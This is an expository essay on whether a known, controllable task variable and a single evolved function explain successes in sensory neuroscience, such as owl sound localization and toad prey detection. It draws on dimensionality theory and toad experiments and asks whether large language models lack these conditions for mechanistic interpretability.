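# Did known stimuli and single functions make sensory neuroscience succeed, and do language models lack them?

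## The argument and the terms it uses

Sensory neuroscience is the study of how nervous systems turn light, sound, odor and other physical signals into activity that guides behavior. In some cases, its researchers have found a bottom-up explanation, which accounts for what a system does using measurements of its parts and their connections. A standard example is the explanation of how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. Over the past decade, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have sought the same kind of explanation for artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

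How much the owl work should encourage researchers who study language models depends on why it succeeded. On one view, it succeeded because the experimenters knew which property of the input mattered and could control it, and because the circuit they studied served one function that evolution had shaped. Language models, which people use for tasks from translation to programming, appear to lack both advantages. If this view is right, success with the owl is weak evidence that the same approach will work on a language model.

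### Responses, tuning curves and lesions

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. Its response to a stimulus is the change in its spiking when the stimulus appears, which an experimenter can record with a fine electrode and measure in spikes per second. A tuning curve is a plot of that response against one stimulus parameter. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, fire fastest when an edge at one particular angle crosses one patch of the visual field, and more slowly as the edge tilts away from that angle. Their tuning curves for angle therefore have a single hump. A stimulus space is the set of inputs an experimenter can present, described by the parameters that vary. The space of edges is low-dimensional because a few numbers, such as angle, position and speed,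 describe every edge in it.

A tuning curve shows what a neuron's activity correlates with, but not what the neuron contributes. Jonas and Kording (2017) note in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that a neuron can be upstream or downstream of a calculation and still appear tuned to the result. To find out what a part contributes, experimenters remove or silence it and see what changes. This is called a lesion in neuroscience and an ablation in research on artificial networks.

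Lesions can mislead too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region immediately disrupted singing, while permanently destroying it caused only a passing deficit. The brief silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerated the region's own role in singing. Language models pose a similar problem, because later components partly compensate for an ablated one.

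### Two explained systems

A sound from a barn owl's left reaches the owl's left ear slightly before its right. That time difference is a task variable, a quantity in the input that the system must track to do its task, and it is a single number. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure it. Signals from the two ears travel in opposite directions along delay lines, fibers that connect to each neuron in a row in turn. Each neuron fires most when the two signals arrive together. When the left ear's signal starts first, it travels further along the row before the two meet, so the position of the most active neuron indicates where the sound came from. In the following decades experimenters largely confirmed this in barn owls, including the delay lines and the neurons that detect coincidences.

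In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 essay on method, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues use this history to argue that the order of the work mattered. Jeffress had the problem and a possible solution before anyone had the circuit, and they find it hard to imagine that recordings and anatomy alone would have led to so rich an account. They also report that gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit. Researchers knew what to look for in the gerbil because they knew the task variable, but they still had to take measurements in the gerbil to find out how it solves the problem.

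Weakly electric fish are the other example. They produce an oscillating electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. When two fish discharge at the same frequency, each changes its frequency so that they stop jamming each other. In 1963 Watanabe and Takeda triggered this response in a fish in a small tank by recording its field, shifting the frequency slightly and playing it back. Walter Heiligenberg later traced the circuit behind the response from sensory input to motor output, and Krakauer and colleagues call his account perhaps the most complete for any vertebrate circuit.

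### Inside a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The network then produces a probability for each possible next token.

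Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, to improve a quantity called the training objective. For a language model, the objective at first is to predict the next token accurately across a vast body of text. Developers then train the model on examples of following instructions, on rewards that reflect human raters' judgments of its answers, and on writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Earlier language networks typically learned one job, such as translation or judging whether a review is positive. Models trained to predict text at scale can do a vast range of jobs, and Keller and Eisenmann stress that nobody can foresee all of these abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture.

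A network's internal activity is the vectors and other numbers it computes as it runs, the counterpart of spikes in a brain. Many artificial neurons, the single units of that activity, respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activity that stand for some property of the input. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of the model. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) recounts that this version steered every conversation to the bridge. Hu and colleagues caution that a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same activity may divide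 it into different features.

A circuit, in a brain or a model, is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identified computation. Interpretability researchers often study how a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". To test a proposed circuit for such a task, they usually ablate everything outside it and check that the model still behaves as before on that task (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*).

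### The premises

The argument has no single founding text. Pieces of it appear in neuroscientists' essays on method and in interpretability researchers' remarks on why their work is hard. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. In the sensory systems that researchers have explained from the bottom up, there was a known, low-dimensional task variable.
2. Experimenters could vary it at will.
3. The circuit served one evolved function, that is, one effect for which natural selection had favored it.
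4. These facts enabled the explanation.
5. General-purpose language models have none of them.

An enabling condition is a fact about a system or experiment that makes a bottom-up explanation possible or much easier. Premise 4 therefore amounts to the claim that the known variable, the experimenter's control over it, and the single function are enabling conditions.

Krakauer and colleagues come closest to stating the neuroscientific half of the argument. They attribute many of the field's most productive moments to researchers who "ingeniously abstracted an animal's *Umwelt*" (the world as the animal senses it) in a way that allowed controlled, repeatable experiments. They also insist that an experimenter should establish what a response does for the animal's survival before calling it a behavior, which is close to the premise about function. On stimulus control, Felsen and Dan (2005), in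 *A natural approach to studying vision*, observe that most current ideas about sensory processing came from simple stimuli with a few adjustable parameters. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that mechanistic theories seem to have become harder to find as experimenters moved from tightly structured tasks to freely behaving animals. That is one researcher's impression, and recording methods changed greatly over the same period, so it supports premise 4 only weakly.

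Interpretability researchers supply most of the case for premise 5. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that nobody knows the range of functions an artificial neuron might perform. A unit that responds to pictures of dogs might detect a head, an ear, a patch of fur or something that tends to appear alongside dogs, so a researcher cannot list a few hypotheses and test between them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues more generally that interpretability remains largely qualitative because functions that involve meaning "resist mathematical characterization". For example, "being about a legal dispute" has no unit of measurement, unlike the difference in when a sound reaches each ear.

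Researchers can pick a task for the model, but Rai and colleagues point out that a task in circuit research is a human concept represented by a dataset of examples, and the model's machinery may not be divided the same way. They wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself, and looked for a circuit for each variant in up to three models. The circuits for two variants each worked on the other's examples in only 43 of 136 comparisons. In 86 comparisons, only one of the two circuits worked on the other's examples, and in 7 neither did.

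AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but bases it on complexity. It argues that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture what a model's terabytes of weights do without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. That reasoning would apply equally to a huge network with one clear function and a single known input variable, whereas the argument about enabling conditions would not. Evidence for one argument is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

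### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

How much follows from premise 4 depends on how strongly one reads it. If the conditions are necessary, nobody can explain a system from the bottom up without them, so bottom-up explanation of general-purpose language models is impossible unless premise 5 is false. Krakauer and colleagues lean toward this reading for sound localization, calling the behavioral analysis and the hypothesized algorithm "necessary prerequisites" for identifying the circuit. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that the conditions are necessary.

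*Tracing Thought in Language Models* retells how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from a cat's visual cortex in 1958, tried stimuli for hours with little effect until the moving edge of a glass slide in their projector cast a shadow and the neuron fired strongly. While recording, they discovered that the edge's angle mattered, and only then could they vary it systematically. The episode is evidence against needing to know the relevant variable in advance, but not against needing to find it eventually. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. It starts from natural stimuli, meaning inputs sampled from what a system ordinarily meets (here, photographs), uses language models to describe what excites and suppresses each neuron in a monkey's visual system, and tests the descriptions by generating new images from them. Success would show that researchers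 can recover relevant variables after the fact. It would not provide a bottom-up explanation, because a description of what excites a neuron does not include how the circuit produces that response.

If the conditions are sufficient, any system that meets all of them will yield an explanation. A counterexample would be a system that has the known variable, the control and the single function but still resists explanation. Electric fish come close, because precise control over a variable did not ensure that it was the right one for the function being studied. For years experimenters applied precisely controlled distortions of the electric field across the whole fish. It later emerged that the fish process these wide distortions as communication signals, whereas prey distort the field only locally. Once researchers had tracked fish hunting in three dimensions and begun applying local distortions,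 they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that treats the two kinds differently.

The mildest reading is that the conditions only help, by making an explanation more likely or easier to find. No single case can refute that. Testing it would require comparing systems with and without the conditions, matched for size, recording technology and effort, and the claim would fail if both kinds yielded explanations equally often. It would also fail if control did harm. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, argue that it often does, because models developed under one narrow manipulation tend to capture little outside it. Their example from machine learning is a face-recognition network that succeeds because its training photographs vary in lighting, expression and angle, and would fail badly after training on a tightly controlled set. But that example concerns making a network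 perform well, which is a different goal from explaining how it does so. Nastase and colleagues also accept that testing hypotheses requires controlled experiments, though they object to where the hypotheses come from. Tony Movshon, in Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, argues that researchers need not study vision with images of the natural world just because it evolved for that world.

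Even a clear difference in success rates would not show what caused it. The explained circuits also tend to be small and close to the sense organs, which could have made them easier to explain. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, proposes gradual optimization as another enabling condition. Brains and neural networks both change by small adjustments that must keep the whole system working. The essay speculates that this ties internal activity closely to the outside world, which would explain why researchers find interpretable units in both and far fewer in a computer chip. If that is right, language models also meet the condition that made the success possible.

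### The asymmetry of access

Language models also have advantages as research subjects that no animal has. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and study exactly the same units the next day. They know the strength and sign of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not reveal. They can ablate any part or set it to any value, and different laboratories can study the same model. A neurophysiologist records from a small sample of cells, and only while the probe is in place and the animal is alive. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists most of these advantages, and Olah made a similar case to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in 2026. By one attendee's account, he argued that if researchers cannot figure out language models, they probably cannot figure out the brain either.

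Because of the asymmetry, premise 5 needs more careful wording. An experimenter can control every token of a language model's input, but doesn't know what to vary because there is no short list of parameters that describes the inputs in terms of what the model must track.

Access alone has often failed to fill that gap. Biologists have the full wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still cannot say how it gives rise to much of the worm's behavior. Jonas and Kording had unrestricted access to a simulated microprocessor, but this did not lead them to understand how it works. The Transmitter's *Trading places* explains that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a network of 100 units, a researcher could silence 2<sup>100</sup> different subsets, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Researchers did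 not have to search the owl's brain that way, because they already had Jeffress's hypothesis about a single variable and could use it to choose the few experiments worth doing.

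## Theory: how a simple task limits what recordings can show

Knowing the task variable helped owl researchers choose their experiments. A simple task may also help by making the recordings themselves simple. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, recounts that from the early 2000s, neuroscientists who recorded dozens or hundreds of neurons often found that a handful of shared patterns accounted for most of the activity. This was surprising, because the brain regions involved can contain millions of neurons. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, gathered 20 such experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, and worked out how much of the simplicity could have come from the tasks.

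### Counting dimensions

Suppose an experimenter records M neurons and averages each one's firing rate over many repetitions of a task. At any moment the M rates mark a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and as the task unfolds the point traces a curve. The curve usually stays close to a flat subspace with far fewer than M dimensions. If two neurons' rates always rise and fall together, for example, one number describes both.

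To count the dimensions, Gao and colleagues start with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which the activity varies most and the variance μ along each. They then compute a quantity called the participation ratio:

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

D is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten directions. For typical recordings, keeping D directions preserves about 80 to 90% of the variance.

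### How the task caps the count

Suppose a monkey's reach for a target lasts a time T. The pattern of activity across its neurons cannot change instantly, and the correlation time τ is roughly how long it takes to become appreciably different. As the pattern changes, it traces a curve that can bend into a new dimension only about once every τ, so it can explore at most about T/τ dimensions. When the similarity between patterns falls off with time in a bell shape, as it did in the monkeys' data, the exact calculation gives √(2/π) T/τ, or about 0.8 T/τ.

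Now let the monkey reach in any direction around a circle, a range of 2π radians. Directions closer together than some angle Δ, roughly the width of a neuron's tuning curve for direction, produce similar activity. By the same reasoning, direction alone allows about 0.8 × 2π/Δ dimensions. The total is largest if time and direction contribute independently, in which case the two numbers multiply. The result is the neural task complexity, or NTC:

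NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4T / (τΔ)

For a task with K parameters, each with a range L and a correlation length λ, the general formula is:

NTC = C × (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_K)

C is a constant that depends on how the similarity falls off. The experimenter fixes the ranges by designing the task, while the correlation lengths depend on the brain and have to come from recordings. Gao and colleagues prove that D can never exceed either the NTC or the number of recorded neurons:

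D ≤ min(M, NTC)

The proof uses the fact that D is the same whether it is calculated from the similarities between all pairs of neurons or between all pairs of task conditions. In the second version, the top of the fraction depends only on each condition's similarity to itself, and the bottom is the sum of the squares of all the similarities. Gao and colleagues then remove structure from the data in steps. Setting the similarity between distant conditions to zero shrinks the bottom of the fraction, so D rises. Replacing a group of unequal similarities with their average also raises D, because equal numbers have a smaller sum of squares than unequal numbers with the same total. The last step treats the parameters as independent, in a way that can only shrink the bottom further. Only the range of each parameter and the smoothness of the activity along it remain, and the resulting D is the NTC.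 Because no step lowers D, the D of the real data cannot be higher than the NTC.

### Two reaching monkeys

Gao and colleagues applied the formula to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G, as they reached in eight directions. The average reach took 600 milliseconds.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded (M) | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation time (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
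| Correlation length for direction (Δ) | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality (D) | 7.1 | 4.6 |

For monkey H, the NTC is 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82), or 10.5. Because the task limits dimensionality to about that number, the gap between 109 neurons and 7.1 dimensions is not by itself a discovery about motor cortex.

The theory allows three regimes. If D is close to M and far below the NTC, the number of recorded neurons limits the recording, and recording more may reveal more dimensions. If D is close to the NTC and far below M, the task limits the recording. The activity has already explored about as many dimensions as the task and its own smoothness allow, so recording more neurons would add none, and only a richer task could. If D is far below both, something in the circuit itself must be confining the activity.

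Gao and colleagues place both monkeys in the task-limited regime, although monkey G's dimensionality is only about half of its cap. They predict that even recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would reveal at most 10.5 dimensions for one monkey and 8.6 for the other. The prediction assumes that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, which might not hold if new electrodes reached a different region or cell type.

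They could not add neurons to test this, so they removed some. Discarding two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, made little difference to D, while analyzing shorter stretches of the reach lowered D roughly in proportion. For other data, *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reports that the participation ratio depends strongly on the number of recorded neurons unless researchers correct for it by extrapolation. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the measured value stabilized once there were about ten times as many neurons as dimensions. Monkey H had about 15 times as many and monkey G only nine, so the evidence is stronger for monkey H.

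A dimensionality near the cap is weak evidence about how a circuit works. Gao and colleagues show that smooth but otherwise random activity reaches the NTC exactly. The 2026 paper *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* reports a similar finding and argues for stronger experimental tests. A dimensionality far below the cap is more informative. Gao and colleagues simulated 400 neurons in which signals passed along a hidden chain and grew at each link. Because the activity changed quickly, the NTC was 102, but the strong patterns at the end of the chain dominated, so D was only 40.

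### How many neurons are enough

A recording could have the right number of dimensions and still distort the shape of the activity. Gao and colleagues compare recording a few neurons to looking at a shadow of the curve that the activity traces in a space with one axis per neuron. If each pattern involves many neurons, the curve lies at a random angle to the axes, and almost any shadow has roughly the right shape. If the activity lies mostly along one neuron's axis, a recording without that neuron misses most of the curve.

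For activity spread across many neurons, they derive a sufficient number to record:

M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

Here ε is the worst fractional error in the distance between any two points on the curve, N is the total number of neurons in the circuit, and the c's are constants. M grows in proportion to the number of task parameters but only with the logarithm of the NTC. M also depends on N only through its logarithm, and in simulations the effect of N leveled off for very large circuits, leaving roughly M = (log NTC + 3.5K)/ε². With logarithms to base 10 and an error of 20%, making the NTC ten times larger raises M by about 25 neurons, while adding a task parameter raises it by almost 90.

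Gao and colleagues use the theory to plan a harder experiment in which a monkey reaches to any point on a sphere. From the average τ and Δ of the two monkeys, they estimate an NTC of 25.4, so about 300 neurons should recover the activity to within 20%. They also tested the theory on the existing data by treating all the recorded neurons as the whole circuit and sampling subsets. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the reach's duration, as predicted.

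This result explains how neuroscientists could get a reasonable picture of activity in simple tasks from a tiny fraction of the cells. Researchers who study language models already record every unit, so it helps them little. The cap on dimensionality matters more to them.

### Separate stimuli and sets of prompts

Some experiments use distinct stimuli, such as photographs, instead of varying a continuous parameter. If each of P stimuli produces one average response, the responses are P points and span at most P dimensions, so the NTC is P. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues use the dimensionality expected if the responses were random and unrelated to one another. For a recording of M neurons, this is P / (1 + P/M), or about 0.9P when M is ten times P. A result far below this baseline suggests that the circuit confines its responses to fewer dimensions, and a result above it suggests that the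 circuit actively separates them.

The theory helped prompt an experiment with a much larger P. Kenneth Harris heard Surya Ganguli, one of the theory's developers, present it in 2015, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*. Harris and colleagues later recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex while the animals viewed around 3,000 natural scenes. About 1,000 dimensions accounted for 95% of the activity that the images drove, whereas simple tuning to properties such as orientation would account for about 30 dimensions.

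The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose a researcher runs 200 prompts through a language model and records one vector of 4,000 numbers for each, at the last token. The measured dimensionality cannot exceed 200, and random responses would give 200 / (1 + 200/4,000), or about 190. A value of 150 would therefore mostly reflect the number of prompts, even though it is small compared with 4,000 units. A value of 12 would be more interesting but still ambiguous, because if the prompts all followed one template, the responses might be similar just because the inputs were. A circuit found on such narrow prompts needs the same caution.

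A template can also make the cap too high to be useful. If the two names in the sentence about Mary and John going to the store vary over 100 options and the place over 20, there are 100 × 99 × 20, or 198,000, prompts. The NTC is then also 198,000, far more than the number of units in a typical layer. Reach direction can take an unlimited number of values, yet the NTC for reaches all the way around the circle was only about 10, because neighboring directions produced similar activity and the experimenters knew which directions were neighbors. There is no agreed scale that places "Mary" near some names and far from others.

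### When nobody knows the parameters

Most terms of the general formula can't be specified for ordinary text. Nobody has a list of the parameters, so K and the ranges L are unknown. The correlation length λ requires a distance between inputs, and there is no standard distance between a recipe and a legal dispute. Position in the text is still a usable parameter and plays the role of time, so a researcher could measure how quickly a model's activity changes from token to token and use that to cap the dimensionality for a single document. Across documents, the only remaining cap is P, which rises with every document the researcher adds.

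The researcher can still measure D for a language model without knowing any parameters, but has no number to compare it with. If a model's activity on a million documents had far fewer dimensions than the model has units, the researcher could not tell whether the text or the model's machinery was responsible. Using distances inside the model as the missing scale would not help, because the cap would then come from the activity it is supposed to explain.

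### Few variables, many dimensions

D measures linear dimensionality, the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the activity. Perich calls this embedding dimensionality. Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activity lies. In Perich's example, a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane occupies three dimensions, but two coordinates still locate any word printed on it. Similarly, the activity of grid cells, which are neurons that help rats navigate, occupies about six linear dimensions but lies on the surface of a doughnut shape, where two coordinates are enough. Theorists had predicted the doughnut shape before anyone found it.

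The linear dimensionality of neural activity can be far larger than the number of variables the activity encodes. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows this for neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves. When tuning is narrow, each neuron responds to only a small part of a variable's range, so different groups of neurons become active as the variable changes, and each group adds new axes. For one variable, halving the width of the tuning curves doubles the linear dimensionality. With several variables the effect multiplies, so the linear dimensionality grows exponentially with the number of variables. Eight variables with fairly broad tuning give more than 600,000 linear dimensions.

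The NTC behaves in much the same way. If each parameter's range is five times its correlation length, each parameter multiplies the cap by about four, so eight parameters give a cap above 60,000. A stimulus space therefore keeps recordings simple only when it has very few parameters and tuning is broad.

High linear dimensionality therefore doesn't prove that a system tracks many variables, though finding the few variables can be hard. Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024), in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, analyzed recordings of up to 50,000 neurons in mice that saw images rotated to random angles. Since the angle is a single circular variable, the activity patterns should form a ring. When the researchers measured straight-line distances between the patterns, they usually found a shape with three or more holes. When they measured distances along the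 surface the patterns form, the ring appeared for nearly every type of image. They needed many cells and closely spaced angles to find it, and an earlier study that used only eight directions had found more complicated shapes as well as circles. Beshkov and colleagues also knew to look for a ring because the experimenters had varied the rotation.

### Networks trained on simple tasks

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can choose the task and record every unit. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, on 20 simple tasks modeled on animal experiments. They trained ten networks per task, each with 256 recurrent units. To estimate intrinsic dimensionality, they looked at small neighborhoods of the activity, where a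 curved surface is nearly flat, and discarded neighborhoods that were too curved or that the method fit poorly.

In one task, the network receives a direction and must immediately respond in the same direction. Its activity formed a cone, with time along the axis and direction around the rim. Two coordinates describe a cone, and the estimated intrinsic dimension was 2.35. One common linear method gave 7, because the cone tilts into several extra dimensions. The intrinsic estimates for related tasks that require a response to a single direction were between 2.2 and 2.6. Most decision tasks gave 2 to 3, but those with a delay mostly gave 3.5 to 4, because the network had to remember one direction while waiting for another. Tasks that required judging whether two stimuli matched mostly gave 2 to 2.5.

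Linear estimates were less stable. The method that gave 7 for the cone produced values from about 3 to 15 across the tasks, and its estimate often changed when the researchers retrained a network on the same task. The participation ratio ranged from 1 to 5 and could fall below the number of variables the network was tracking, because a single dominant direction pulls it toward 1. The NTC is an upper bound on the participation ratio but not on intrinsic dimensionality. Fadanni and colleagues found that the NTC was generally much larger than the intrinsic dimensionality, though in some cases it was smaller.

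These results support the idea that a task with few variables produces activity with few intrinsic dimensions. The estimates were easy to interpret because each small network learned one task with known variables. A value of 2.35 does not by itself show that the two coordinates are time and direction. Fadanni and colleagues also reanalyzed the mouse recordings with natural images, using data from one animal. The dimensionality remained high after they accounted for curvature, with intrinsic estimates of 215 and 189 in two recordings, far above any in the trained networks. They conclude that the complexity of the stimulus space is a main determinant of intrinsic dimensionality.

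### Simple activity and the work of explaining it

In Gao and colleagues' theory, a small sample of neurons represents the whole population well when each neuron responds to a mixture of task parameters. They note that this mixing also makes it hard to say what any single neuron does. They call the goal of understanding every neuron in regions with such mixing "a seemingly difficult and questionable endeavor" and recommend studying the collective activity instead.

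That is a reasonable aim, but a bottom-up explanation also has to show how the parts and their connections produce the activity. The NTC formula does not include connections, and very different circuits could have the same cap. Perich likewise warns that arguments over whether activity is high- or low-dimensional may never address the processes that neuroscientists hope to understand.

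## Controlled experiments: toad prey capture and fly motion vision

A task with few variables can keep neural activity simple, but researchers still have to identify those variables. Studies of how toads recognize prey and how insects detect motion show two ways to do this. In both cases, experimenters showed animals simple shapes or stripes and controlled the few parameters that described them. If a known, controllable task variable helps make bottom-up explanation possible, its contribution should be easy to see in these experiments.

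### The bug detector that failed

In the 1950s Horace Barlow and Jerome Lettvin each recorded from single neurons in frogs and suggested that one type of retinal ganglion cell acts as a fly or bug detector. Retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. If they were right, the eye recognized the prey and the brain only had to respond.

The physiologists Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls later measured the responses of four classes of ganglion cell in detail and found that none was specific to prey. They also recorded from the optic tectum, the main visual area of a frog's midbrain, and found no cells there that could recognize prey. They proposed that a frog reacts to what it sees without first recognizing it.

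The German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert rejects that proposal in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. A toad that turns toward an object must already have distinguished it from things it ignores, and Ewert found that an object's shape affects turning and snapping in the same way. He did find prey-selective neurons in the tectum. He attributes this to his choice of animal, because common toads discriminate shapes more sharply than water frogs do, and to his method of measuring what the animal treats as prey and then looking for neurons whose responses follow the same pattern.

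### What a toad treats as prey

Beginning in the early 1960s, Ewert's group treated the toad's brain as a black box. They moved small black cardboard shapes around a toad in a horizontal circle, at constant speed against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned toward them in a set time, such as a minute. They varied the shapes' size, proportions, speed and contrast with the background.

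Two measurements of the moving shape turned out to be especially informative. One was its extension parallel to the direction of movement, or ep. The other was its extension across the direction of movement, or ea. The experimenters started with a square 2.5 mm on a side and changed it in three ways:

- When they lengthened ep and kept ea at 2.5 mm, toads turned toward the shape more often, up to a limit.
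- When they lengthened ea and kept ep at 2.5 mm, toads turned toward it less often.
- When they enlarged both together, making bigger and bigger squares, the two effects interacted. Large compact objects resemble predators, and toads avoid them.

A strip 2.5 mm by 20 mm attracts a toad when it moves lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it moves at right angles to its length. The laboratory called the second case an "anti-worm". The rule holds for different directions of movement, so a horizontal strip is a worm when it moves horizontally and an anti-worm when it moves vertically.

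By counting turns, Ewert's group learned that the toad's response depends on how the strip's shape relates to its direction of travel, rather than on either alone. An experimenter who varied only one of them and averaged over the other could have concluded that the one they varied hardly mattered.

### Matching neurons to the behavior

The group then showed the same shapes while recording from neurons, and compared each neuron's tuning curves for ep and ea with the toad's response curves. The retinal ganglion cells' curves did not match the toad's. Different classes of these cells respond most strongly to objects of different sizes, and their responses to a bar depended mainly on ea.

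Cells in the toad's brain did separate the two measurements. T5.1 neurons in the tectum responded more as ep grew, and TH3 neurons in the neighboring pretectum responded more as ea grew. A third type, the tectal T5.2 neurons, responded more to longer ep and less to longer ea, much as the whole toad did.

Ewert proposes that T5.1 cells excite T5.2 cells and TH3 cells inhibit them. A worm-like strip produces strong excitation and weak inhibition, so the T5.2 cell fires. When the same strip moves sideways, inhibition dominates and the cell stays nearly silent. Ewert calls T5.2 cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, a choice that depends on what one thinks the cells are for.

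To test whether these cells contribute to prey capture, the group recorded from them in freely moving toads. When a worm-like strip entered a T5.2 cell's receptive field, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned toward the strip shortly after the peak. If the strip was close and straight ahead, the firing rose quickly, the toad snapped, and the cell fell silent during the snap. An anti-worm of the same size produced one or two spikes, and the toad did not move.

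These recordings show that the cell's activity precedes and predicts the behavior, but another part of the brain could be driving both. Two further results make a causal role more likely. Electrical stimulation of the tectal layer that contains these cells makes a toad turn or snap as if prey were present, although it also activates many neighboring cells and so cannot isolate the contribution of T5.2 cells. Anatomical tracing and electrical tests showed that T5.2 cells send their output to the brain regions that control the jaw and tongue. Ewert doubts that one such neuron is enough to trigger a capture.

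### Removing the inhibition

If the pretectum supplies the inhibition, destroying it should make T5.2 cells respond to anti-worms. Ewert's group tested this by recording from a T5.2 neuron and then passing current through a second electrode to destroy the pretectum on the same side of the brain. Soon afterward, the same neuron responded strongly to the anti-worm, and the toad now turned toward it.

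An electric current also destroys fibers passing through a region, so the lesion could have cut connections between other areas. The group got the same result with kainic acid, a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares passing fibers. Electrical tests confirmed that TH3 cells send signals to the tectum.

Besides removing the distinction between worms and anti-worms, the lesion made tectal cells respond more strongly in general, including to large objects and moving textures that had previously had no effect. Toads misjudged distances, tried to catch images that moved only because the toads themselves had moved, and no longer fled from threats. The experiment therefore shows that the pretectum normally inhibits the tectum and that selectivity depends on this inhibition. It is weaker evidence that TH3 cells in particular supply the measurement of ea. That claim rests mostly on the cells' tuning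 curves and connections.

The account also does not trace the pathway all the way to the muscles. Several types of tectal and pretectal neuron send signals to the motor centers, and in 1997 Ewert wrote that nobody yet knew how those centers decode the combination of signals in amphibians. The account still explains one step from the bottom up, which is how the toad distinguishes worm-like from anti-worm-like objects.

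### What length and width leave out

Ewert acknowledges that ep and ea are not the only properties that matter to a toad. Looming objects make toads flee and stationary barriers make them detour. Color and touch also affect prey capture. Toads can also distinguish between worm-like objects of the same length and width. A toad that is repeatedly shown one such object stops responding to it, but may immediately respond fully to a second one with different markings.

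Contrast also affects how toads catch prey. With a black strip on a white background, toads snap at the leading end, which in a real worm would be the head. With a white strip on a black background, they snap at the trailing end and usually miss, and they discriminate less sharply between shapes. Ewert's explanation is that the toad aims where the scene darkens, which is at the front edge of a black strip and just behind a white one.

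The toad's condition also changes its responses. During the mating season, a toad uses its vision mainly to find partners, and it takes a stronger stimulus to trigger either prey capture or escape. T5.2 cells respond very weakly in unfed toads during the mating season and in well-fed toads during the hunting season. Learning can override the preference for worm-like shapes. If an experimenter repeatedly feeds a toad mealworms by hand, the toad starts trying to catch large moving objects, including the hand. Destroying a part of the forebrain involved in learning restores the original preference.

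The simple curves for ep and ea therefore describe a toad that is hungry, attentive, untrained and out of its mating season, watching dark shapes on a light background. Holding these conditions constant made the pattern visible, but left much of the toad's ordinary behavior out of the explanation.

In one case, tighter control gave a misleading answer. When the group immobilized toads with drugs, tectal neurons responded to the angle an object covered in the visual field, so they treated a small object nearby like a large one farther away. In freely moving toads, tectal neurons responded to the object's actual size, as the toad's behavior does. A researcher recording only from immobilized toads would have chosen the wrong task variable for these cells.

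Ewert knew from the start that toads hunt small moving animals, but he had to discover the relation between ep and ea. He already had a behavior he could count and a short list of visible properties to test, which made it easy to search for the variable before anyone had to look for the neurons.

### The same behavior in a fish

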